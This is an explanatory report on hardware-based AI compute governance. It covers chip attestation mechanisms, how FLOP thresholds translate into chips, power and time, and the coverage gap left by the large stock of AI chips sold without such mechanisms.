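# Coverage gaps in hardware-based AI compute governance: chips without the mechanism and the falling compute threshold

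## What a chip can prove about a training run

Hardware-based compute governance is a group of proposals for overseeing advanced artificial intelligence through the chips used to train it. In the proposals that concern large training runs, each chip would carry a feature that records how much computation the chip has done and signs the record. Researchers call such a feature a hardware-enabled mechanism. A regulator or treaty partner could then learn of any run above a set size without relying on the developer's word. In this report, "equipped" chips have the required mechanism and "unequipped" chips lack it.

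Such a scheme has two gaps. First, it provides no information about unequipped chips. Second, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls every year, so smaller groups of chips, which are harder to notice, begin to matter. Both gaps reduce the scheme's coverage, meaning the share and absolute amount of relevant computing power it can monitor. How serious they are depends partly on what an equipped chip can prove, which depends on what training involves.

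### Why regulators count operations

An AI model consists of a very large number of numerical values, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. To train it, a developer feeds it data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters until its predictions improve. This process consists of arithmetic steps called floating-point operations, or FLOP. The size of a training run, or its "training compute", is the total number of FLOP it takes. The speed of a chip or a cluster of chips is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

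The chips in question are AI accelerators, which are built for AI work in data centres. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100. At its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The European Union's threshold for the most capable models is about 53,000 times that.

Regulators count FLOP because the total roughly indicates what a model will be able to do. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute grows, a pattern known as a scaling law, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. Developers have responded by using more compute. The amount used in the largest runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*).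 OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly a million times as much as the company's first GPT model, released in 2018. The "frontier" refers to the most capable models and the largest training runs at a given time.

Compute also has physical properties that data and algorithms lack. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names the three that writers on the subject usually cite, which are that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. It is detectable because large training runs need buildings full of hardware that draw a great deal of power. It is excludable because a government can stop a sale of chips, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. The concentrated supply chain also makes AI chips easier to regulate. Nvidia dominates their design, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is among the few suppliers of the manufacturing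 equipment. A rule aimed at this chain would leave most computing unaffected. O'Gara and colleagues cite a figure that high-end data centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

Measuring compute also lets regulators act earlier, because a developer can estimate a run's compute before it begins but can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Heim and Koessler call FLOP an imperfect proxy for risk and want a compute threshold to serve as an initial filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. Hooker, a critic whom Ansari cites, thinks fixed thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast.

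### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The threshold dates from 2023. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

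In the United States, the thresholds are now set by state law. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The California and New York laws keep the 10^26 threshold.

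The future of the three state laws depends on Congress, which had passed no comprehensive framework by September 2026. All three let developers meet certain duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). A bipartisan draft bill would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June.

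These laws do not share a settled way of counting compute. The AI Act's recitals include the compute used for all activities that enhance a model before release, such as generating synthetic data and later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the one large run at the start, partly because scaling laws describe pre-training. Anyone who wants a chip to report compute for legal purposes will first have to choose between these conventions.

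The source of the numbers matters more for verification. Ansari reviewed the European, American and British arrangements and found that all rely on figures that developers report themselves. None had an independent technical means of checking that a reported figure was accurate, or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. Self-reporting may be enough when a regulator can fine a company or call its staff as witnesses, but it will not be enough between rival states, which is the situation researchers designed the more ambitious mechanisms for.

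### How a chip attests

Attestation is the technical substitute for the developer's word. An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement from a device about its own identity, state or work. O'Gara and colleagues describe how it would work for counting compute:

1. A security module in the chip generates a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key never leaves the chip. The chip's operator gives the public key to outsiders before any measurement takes place.
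2. Meters in the chip record its activity, for instance the number of clock cycles. Ideally this happens inside a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of the processor that the chip's owner cannot look into or alter.
3. The security module uses the private key to compute a signature over the measurements.
4. The verifier, who might be a regulator, an auditor or a treaty partner, uses the public key to check the signature. If anyone has changed a digit, or if another device produced the figures, the check fails.

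The developer need not hand over the model, the data or the code. The signature proves only that these figures came from this device and that nobody has altered them since. It does not prove that the meter counted correctly, so the signed measurements can also identify the firmware (the low-level software) that the chip has loaded. The verifier must also know that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. Manufacturers currently keep the list that matches keys to chips. For verification between states, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that every party monitoring the manufacturing process should publish its own list, so that others can compare the lists.

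Much of this technology is in commercial use. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) gives the example of Google, which remotely checks that chips in its data centres have not been compromised. Nvidia's H100 accelerator leaves the factory with keys fused into it, refuses firmware that lacks a valid signature, and can produce attestation reports. However, Nvidia designed these features to protect cloud customers from other tenants and from the cloud company, not to stop an owner with physical access to the chip from falsifying its reports.

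### From many chips to one run

A frontier training run uses thousands of chips, and accurate reports from individual chips are not enough to establish what the whole run did. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer with its own data centre that declares it uses 20% of its compute for training and 80% for inference (running finished models for users), when the whole facility is working on one large training run. Each chip's count may be correct even though the declaration is false. O'Gara and colleagues similarly note that a verifier has to know which accelerators belonged to the cluster, since otherwise a developer can report selectively.

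Petrie and Aarne's solution is a ledger that travels with the data. When a chip starts up, the mechanism attached to it wipes the chip's stored data, gives itself a new session number and sets its counter to zero. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the mechanism attaches its whole ledger, which lists every session that could have influenced that data, with the FLOP count for each. The receiving chip's mechanism adds any sessions not already in its own ledger and, for those already there, keeps the higher of the two counts.

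The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 FLOP and passes the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, the first chip would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The ledger instead has one entry of 2,000 and one of 1,000, which add up to the correct 3,000. For a cluster of a million chips, the ledger would take up about 30 megabytes, which is trivial compared with the traffic of a training run. It misses work whose results never leave the chip, such as failed attempts at generating training data.

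Data from outside the cluster is harder to handle, because a file that a developer presents as ordinary training data could contain the results of an earlier run. Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts in freely and log them. For larger amounts, they would require either an auditor to vouch for the data or the mechanism to impose a delay. They estimate that with a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay between runs, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP by chaining runs.

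If an unequipped chip contributes to a run on equipped ones, its contribution arrives as data without a ledger, and the mechanism can flag it. The design therefore offers some protection against mixed clusters, but none against a run carried out entirely on unequipped chips.

The final statement sent to the verifier can be very brief. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible certificate that a model was trained with "less than *X* total FLOP", without giving the exact figure.

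### Three designs for the mechanism

The cheapest design uses performance counters already built into the chip. The H100's counters track operations, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power use, and a manufacturer could adapt them to supply data for signed reports. But engineers added the counters for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. Ansari judges this the weakest of the three designs against a determined opponent, and suitable mainly for domestic regulation where data centre operators cooperate.

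A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, seals the accelerator in a protected enclosure with a second, much simpler processor, called the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world and checks the data and instructions passing in either direction against a set of rules, which authorised parties can update. An update could require signatures from several governments, so that none could change the rules alone. Because the guarantee processor is small and holds no trade secrets, its designers can publish the plans for anyone to inspect.

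The guarantee processor does not have to rely on the accelerator's own results, because it can recompute a random sample of them and compare. Petrie and Aarne think this would need about 1/192 of the computing power of one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. They also estimate that encrypting the traffic leaving an H100 would use about 0.5% of the chip's computing power for its general-purpose connection and about 3% for the faster links between neighbouring accelerators. They favour putting the guarantee processor on the network card, which another company could replace without redesigning the accelerator. Ansari cautions that one processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has yet published how much routing everything through it would reduce performance.

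Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, takes the opposite approach and scatters thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a small but essential piece of the chip's logic and starts with a usage allowance of zero. To raise it, the block generates a random number, an outside authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature. Every operation uses one unit of the allowance. At zero the block halts its piece of logic, and the chip's results become useless. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy about half a percent of an H100. Anyone trying to use the chip without permission would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against known kinds of attack.

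Security blocks limit a chip to the amount of use the authority has licensed. The authority therefore knows the most the chip can have computed, but not which training run the operations went into. An advantage of this design is that the chip stops working if its owner never contacts the authority, whereas a chip that only reports can keep computing after the reports stop. (A flexHEG can do either, depending on its rules.) This advantage, too, is limited to chips that contain the blocks.

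### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari reviewed the literature from 2022 to 2026, reduced its proposals to 20 mechanisms and rated the feasibility of each. Several mechanisms have more than one rating, because a demanding version can become feasible years after an easy one.

| Rating | Criterion | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Prototypes or products work today | Cloud companies' usage records; recognition of AI workloads at cooperative providers; coarse power monitoring; trade-data analysis; physical inspection; denial of cloud access; export controls; licensing that relies on reported figures |
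| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers; chip location by software; chip registries; attestation with existing commercial features; outside limits on cluster size; wider supply-chain controls |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip FLOP metering; workload attestation; proof of training; flexHEG claims; attestation that can withstand a state; off-switches; remote disablement; hardware-enforced licensing |
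| Speculative | A concept without a clear path | Joint cryptographic control of training runs by several parties; networking limits inside the chip |

Ansari's main finding is that a domestic regulator can do much of its work with mechanisms from the upper half of the table, but treaty verification needs mechanisms that still require research. These are on-chip metering, proof of training, flexHEG claims and off-switches. Ansari also places physical inspection and supply-chain controls at the core of a treaty regime. Those largely exist, but they do not measure the FLOP used in a training run.

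The ratings are one author's reading of published work. Ansari preferred the more cautious view where sources disagreed and allows that secret or proprietary projects may be further along. The ratings fit what the designers report. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype, but it only measures power use. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequately secure mechanisms. Replacing old chips with new ones would take years more.

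Equipped chips can also fail if someone tampers with them. Owners keep their chips for years, and no known enclosure or circuit is certain to withstand a state with a specialised laboratory. Most designers therefore settle for tamper evidence, which means that interference leaves traces an inspector can find later. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for verifying past training, because a run above the threshold needs a great many chips, and nobody could expect to tamper with that many unnoticed. Ansari compares it to International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which are likely to reveal diversion of nuclear material but do not make it impossible. But someone must inspect the chips, and evidence found afterwards does not stop a run. A state that promises never to train a certain kind of model would need chips that disable themselves when someone breaks in.

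### What the whole scheme has to assume

For signed reports from chips to bring every dangerous training run to light, three conditions must hold:

1. Every chip that could contribute to such a run is equipped, or the regulator can account for it in some other way.
2. Equipped chips report truthfully, and their reports add up to whole runs.
3. The threshold still marks the dangerous runs.

Almost all the engineering in the flexHEG and off-switch papers goes into making equipped chips report truthfully. That work is hard and far from finished, but completing it would not help meet the other two conditions. Petrie and colleagues carefully limit their claim to states being able to verify that no model above a threshold had ever been trained on "a particular set of flexHEG devices". The proof covers only that set. An attestation carries no information about a chip that never responds, so a verifier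 can't distinguish a scrapped chip from one running in an undeclared building.

The threshold can fail even if every chip in the world has the mechanism and reports accurately. As the compute needed for a given capability falls, a training run below the threshold can produce a model that would have required a run above it a few years earlier. The chips then report the run's size correctly, but no rule requires anyone to review it. The complaint in Brussels is the reverse, that the 10^25 FLOP threshold now catches too many models.

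## Turning a compute threshold into chips, time and buildings

An inspector cannot observe 10^25 FLOP directly, but can count chips, read an electricity meter and ask how long a cluster has been running. One multiplication connects these observations to the threshold. The European Commission (2025) gives it in guidelines for developers who must work out whether the AI Act's threshold applies to them:

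FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference chip. Its peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so one H100 performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year (10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7). Reaching 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 800 chip-years, such as 800 chips running for a year or 9,600 chips running for a month.

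The number of chips and the number of seconds are matters of fact. The other two factors need more care.

### Utilisation and precision

Utilisation is the average share of its peak speed that a chip achieves over the run. It stays well below 100% because a chip often waits for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier step of the calculation to finish. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's database of AI models, gives 30% to 50% for large runs. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 1,600 H100-years at 20% utilisation and about 530 at 60%.

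Idle months lower a cluster's average utilisation more than broken chips do. Chips failed about every three hours while Meta trained its Llama 3 models, yet Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this lowered utilisation by only 1%. A cluster that trains at 40% utilisation for nine months and then sits idle for three averages 30% over the year.

Numerical precision is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. With fewer bits, the chip rounds more coarsely and works faster. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. In 2025 Erben and colleagues described 16-bit training as the industry standard, at least publicly, and 8-bit training as promising.

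The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, guidance from an association of large AI developers, recommends the same. Erben and colleagues' view supports this rule, since they think precision makes only a marginal difference to the capability of models trained with the same number of FLOP. Under the rule, a developer that switches from 16 bits to 8 can reach 10^25 FLOP in about 400 H100-years, if utilisation doesn't fall. An inspector's yearly totals may therefore be too low by a factor of two if they are based on 16-bit speeds.

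### Checking the formula against a real model

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s, provides a check because its training compute can also be calculated without reference to hardware. This second method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (word fragments) and then by six, because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. With 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation that includes the extra work long texts require gives 4.06 × 10^25.

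At 40% utilisation, 16,384 H100s would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is consistent with the two to four months that Erben and colleagues say leading training runs usually last. This check is loose because 30% utilisation would imply 90 days, which also falls within that range. Where developers publish enough detail to apply both methods, the two estimates usually agree to within a factor of two.

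The Commission lets developers use either method and asks for estimates accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used slightly more than 10^25.

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulators. It is simple, works for any style of training, and does not require developers to reveal a model's design. But chip-hours do not show what the chips were doing. The Commission lets developers leave some work out of the compute total, such as safety tests and failed experiments whose results they discard, but those jobs use the same chips as the training run. A total based on chip-hours can therefore exceed the total that counts in law, even when the developer reports correctly.

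### What clusters of different sizes can do

Clusters contain many kinds of chip, so researchers add them up in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, according to its *FAQ* on chip ownership. By this measure, one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. For chips with no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed, so a chip's rating can depend on the number format used.

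The table assumes 16-bit training at 40% utilisation, without a break, and about 1 kilowatt (kW) of power per H100-equivalent. The times are rounded.

| H100-equivalents | Power | FLOP in a year | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 2 × 10^23 | 50 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | 1.25 × 10^24 | 8 years | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1.25 × 10^25 | 10 months | 8 years |
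| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.25 × 10^26 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 1.25 × 10^27 | 3 days | 1 month |

Sixteen H100s fill two of Nvidia's standard servers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the middle three sizes. A hundred H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre container. A thousand typically need air-cooled chillers, which hospitals and supermarkets also have. Ten thousand take up roughly 2,000 square metres and need large chiller plants or rows of cooling towers, which are unusual on a building that small. These differences largely determine whether outsiders can find an undeclared site.

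The Colossus 1 data centre became the world's largest cluster in September 2024, when it reached 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI finds that the record has since doubled every seven months, and projected that several sites would reach about a million H100-equivalents during 2026. A cluster of that size could perform 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP (about 8,000 H100-years) was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

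The figure of 1 kW is a compromise between the H100 and newer chips, which do more arithmetic per watt. An H100 chip alone draws up to 700 watts. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at about 10.2 kW, or 1.3 kW per chip, and Epoch AI's allowance for cooling and other losses brings that to about 1.4 kW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the computing hardware at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 MW in November. Epoch AI had projected about a million H100-equivalents there by that month, or 0.8 kW each. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20% to 50%. The table's power column is therefore about right for a new site and too low for one full of H100s.

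An inspector can also work backwards, estimating compute from a building's power capacity. A building with 10 MW of capacity could hold about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in a month. This is only an upper limit, because the chips might be used to serve customers or run hundreds of small jobs. Average power readings understate capacity, since Epoch AI reports that large AI data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average. A site that averages 10 MW therefore probably has a capacity of 12.5 to 17 MW.

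### Limits on runs and limits on clusters

A regulator can set a threshold in FLOP to limit a training run, or in FLOP/s to limit a cluster. The revoked American executive order had a threshold for training runs and, as Heim and Koessler point out, also required reports on clusters above a certain speed. Some treaty proposals also combine both kinds of threshold.

Checking a run limit requires records covering weeks or months, whether a developer's logs or signed reports from chips. An inspector can check a cluster limit on site by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, without knowing the utilisation or the duration of a run. A limit of 10^18 FLOP/s, for example, allows about 1,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. However, a cluster limit also covers clusters that only run finished models for users, and the rule has to specify which chips count as one cluster.

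A limit on a run's total compute doesn't limit how long the run can take, so any cluster will exceed it eventually. The table's 1,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10^26 FLOP in eight years. If a scheme ignores clusters below a certain size because they are too small to matter, its designer has assumed a maximum run length, perhaps without noticing. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the smallest cluster that matters is 800 H100-equivalents if runs last at most a year, 400 if they can last two years, and 3,200 if they last at most three months.

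Erben and colleagues report a belief among researchers that training runs are unlikely ever to last more than a year. The reasoning is that a developer with a fixed budget and deadline gets more training time by starting earlier, but has to use slower chips and worse algorithms. If the amount of training that a given budget buys per month grows by a factor of *g* each year, a run of *L* years achieves a total proportional to *L*/*g*^*L*, which is greatest when *L* = 1/ln *g*. If chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and nothing else changes, the best length is about three years. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, *g* is 4.2 and the best length falls to about eight months.

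This model suits a company that can buy new chips at any time. A group with a fixed stock of unequipped chips gains nothing by waiting for better hardware, but it still gains by waiting for better algorithms. With the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, its best run would last about 11 months. If algorithms improved by only 50% a year, that run would last two and a half years. A designer who treats one year as the maximum therefore assumes that software progress stays fast and that the group can't work better methods into a run that has already started.

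Training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI broke down the growth of the largest runs since 2018 and found that training time had increased by a factor of about 1.5 a year, the number of chips by 1.7 and the speed of each chip by 1.4. Utilisation had barely changed. A cluster limit constrains the number and speed of chips but not how long a developer trains.

### Common mistakes in the conversion

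The way manufacturers list chip speeds makes it easy to mix up precisions. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers, with an asterisk because that speed assumes "sparsity", a technique that sets half the parameters in each small group to zero so that the chip can skip them. Without sparsity the speed is half as high, which gives the figure of 989 trillion. The 8-bit figure, 3,958 trillion, also assumes sparsity. Someone who uses it for a 16-bit run and assumes full utilisation will conclude that one H100 performs 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP a year. That is ten times too high, so they would expect 80 chips to do the work of 800.

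Even careful researchers often assume full utilisation. Heim and Koessler do so in what they call a simplified explanation, where they calculate that an A100 performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At 40% utilisation the figure is about 7.5 × 10^19. The assumption does little harm when a regulator is deciding which clusters to watch, since it overstates their capacity, but it does more harm when the regulator checks a declaration. If a developer declares 10^25 FLOP and has used 800 H100-years at 40% utilisation, a regulator who assumes full utilisation expects about 320 H100-years and will suspect the developer of hiding a second run in the remaining 480.

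Counting chips instead of H100-equivalents can change which of two clusters ranks as larger. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, about 50% more chips than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. But an A100 counts as about 0.32 of an H100, so OpenAI's cluster amounted to about 7,900 H100-equivalents, less than half of Meta's 16,384. A limit expressed in chips also becomes looser over time. If chips keep getting faster by a factor of 1.4 a year, a limit of 10,000 chips will allow more than five times as much computing power after five years.

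## Chips already sold without the mechanism

A law that requires a hardware mechanism in new chips does not change the chips customers already own, which keep working for years. Manufacturers add to the number of chips without the mechanism until every new chip has it. After that, the number falls only when owners retire their chips, destroy them or fit them with a substitute for the mechanism.

In *Part III* of the series that includes their flexHEG designs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out that chips already sold without the mechanism are a problem only for rules meant to bind everyone. If a developer makes a promise about one named data centre, chips elsewhere are irrelevant. But Aarne and Petrie expect most real policy goals to need some assurance about everyone.

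### The size of the stock and its owners

Customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). None of these chips has the mechanism, because no commercial chip can yet meter and sign its own FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation. The other 4 to 8 million were still being shipped or installed, and installation takes weeks or months.

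The stock tripled during 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected similar growth for the year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. At these rates, the total would reach roughly 50 to 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Everyone else, including smaller cloud companies, owned about 24%, or nearly 5 million H100-equivalents. If a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes 800 H100-years, this last group's chips alone could perform about 6,000 such runs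 a year.

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones using them. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but both rented nearly all of them from cloud companies. A regulator should therefore ask the cloud companies where the chips are, but may have to ask the companies renting them about a training run.

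These estimates are good enough for planning but not for verification. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* derives them from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports, and the top of most of its 90% intervals is about twice the bottom. It covers only five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), though they supply the large majority of AI compute.

### How long new chips take to displace old ones

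CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers only the development of a secure mechanism. Petrie and Aarne estimate how long equipped chips would take to replace unequipped ones in frontier training. They allow manufacturers one to four years from the start of the work to add the mechanism to all leading chip designs. This range is a rough guess because Nvidia does not publish its design schedules, though some sources say a major change takes three years from design to rollout.

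Older chips are estimated to stay useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after the equipped generation goes on sale, a range taken from an Epoch AI study of successive generations of Nvidia chips. Including the time needed to bring equipped chips to market, the full transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers began work in January 2027, frontier training would finish moving to equipped chips between late 2030 and late 2034.

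An old chip drops out of frontier training because newer chips supply so much more compute, but it still does as many operations per second as on the day it was sold. The H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B could repeat that run in 2034 if they still worked, and it would still exceed 10^25 FLOP. The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years is therefore too short for a regulator who wants to know about every run above a fixed number of FLOP, though it suits one who cares only about the largest runs of the day.

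Petrie and Aarne want flexHEGs in large-scale use by 2027. Companies plan enormous data centre construction between 2025 and 2030, and AI development after 2030 may take place on the same hardware. Even on the most optimistic estimate, a manufacturer that started in January 2027 would not have chip designs with flexHEGs ready until the very end of that year. This is partly why they also consider ways to modify chips after sale.

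It may make sense to require the mechanism before anyone has agreed how to use it because, as CNAS points out, governments can leave security features built into chips unused until a need arises. A simple model illustrates the drawback of waiting.

### A model of the unequipped stock

Let *S* be the world's total AI compute in year 0, and suppose that every chip sold from then on has the mechanism. If the total grows by a factor of *g* each year, it reaches *S* × *g*^*t* after *t* years. If nobody retires any chips, the chips without the mechanism still provide *S*, and their share of the total is 1/*g*^*t*. With growth of 2.5 times a year, that share falls to 40% after one year, 16% after two and 6.4% after three.

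The amount of unequipped compute has not fallen. If year 0 had been the end of 2025, about 94% of the world's compute would have the mechanism by the end of 2028, but 20 million unequipped H100-equivalents would remain, enough for 25,000 runs of 10^25 FLOP a year. Reporting coverage only as a percentage would hide this remaining compute.

If the requirement starts *D* years late, the unequipped stock grows to *S* × *g*^*D*. The table starts from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and ignores retirements.

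| Yearly growth of total compute | Unequipped share 1, 2 and 3 years after the requirement starts | Unequipped H100-equivalents if it starts at the end of 2026, 2027 or 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50%, 25%, 13% | 40, 80 or 160 million |
| 2.5 times | 40%, 16%, 6.4% | 50, 125 or 310 million |
| 3 times | 33%, 11%, 3.7% | 60, 180 or 540 million |

Faster growth in the stock of compute makes the unequipped share fall sooner, but it also means that each year of delay adds more unequipped compute. If the stock grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, a one-year delay adds unequipped compute equal to 1.5 times the entire stock at the start of that year.

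Petrie and Aarne give a range of one to four years for adding the mechanism. If manufacturers begin in January 2027, every new chip will have it from some date between the start of 2028 and the start of 2031. In the model, the stock of chips without it would by then be between 125 million and about 2 billion H100-equivalents. The upper figure is about 1,300 times the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* lists as the largest known AI data centre. That figure is not a forecast, as Petrie and Aarne doubt that compute can keep growing exponentially past 2030, because the chips would begin to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity production.

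### Testing the growth rate

The growth rate of 2.5 times a year is for the compute sold each quarter, not the total stock. The two grow at the same rate only after sales have grown steadily for several years. The quarterly sales in Epoch AI's January 2026 table add up to a stock of about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 6.9 million at the end of 2024. The stock therefore grew 4.4 times in 2024, and it grew 2.9 times in 2025 based on the later figure of 20 million for the end of that year.

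If sales in 2026 were 2.5 times those of 2025, the stock would grow about 2.6 times, which matches Epoch AI's November figure. Growth would then slow towards 2.5 times a year. So the model's rate is slightly low for the next year or two and reasonable after that, as long as sales keep growing at the present pace.

Sales of AI chips may not keep growing quickly. Some evidence suggests that their growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds the slowdown statistically insignificant and says it may reflect a pause between chip generations. Money also limits sales. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep rising quickly.

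Relying on sales of new, equipped chips to shrink the unequipped share of compute works well only while the industry keeps growing at its present rate. If sales stopped growing in year 0 and stayed at the previous year's level, 36% of the world's compute would still be unequipped after three years of equipped sales, compared with 6.4% if growth had continued.

### How long the old chips last

In the model, only retirement reduces the stock of unequipped chips without action by a regulator. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals. It says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact lifespan is disputed, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

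Fast growth also makes the stock young. If it grows 2.5 times a year, 60% of the chips (by computing power) are less than a year old and 84% are less than two years old, so few will wear out soon after year 0. If every chip lasts exactly six years, 94% of the unequipped stock still works after three years and 60% after five, and the rest stops working in the sixth year. If every chip lasts only three years, 90% still works after one year, 64% after two and none after three. The assumed lifetime therefore affects the absolute amount of unequipped computing power more than anything else in the model, and it is among the least certain numbers.

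Events in 2026 point towards the longer lifetimes. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that dates from 2024, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI also reports that the hourly rental price of AI chips rose by about 30%. When compute is this scarce, owners have little reason to switch off working chips. Owners who do replace their chips may sell the old ones, so a company can retire a chip from its accounts without reducing the world's stock.

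### A census and a registry

Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census of existing chips, compiled from manufacturers' records and any government registries. They expect the census to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because the vast majority of the chips belong to a few multinational companies, sit in a limited number of large data centres, and fall under export-control record-keeping rules. Inventories from five companies would account for 71% of the world's compute.

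The rest would take more work, because a manufacturer's records often show only the first buyer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip companies record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. The final owner may be a joint venture between an AI company, a data centre developer and outside investors. A census that supports inspections has to trace each chip to a particular building.

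Aarne and Petrie accept that it would be "practically quite difficult to reach perfect coverage" with a census. It would also be hard to prove that no government has a secret data centre, since a government may be able to make companies under its jurisdiction falsify their records. They still think unaccounted compute could fall to a level comparable with other marginal sources, such as consumer chips.

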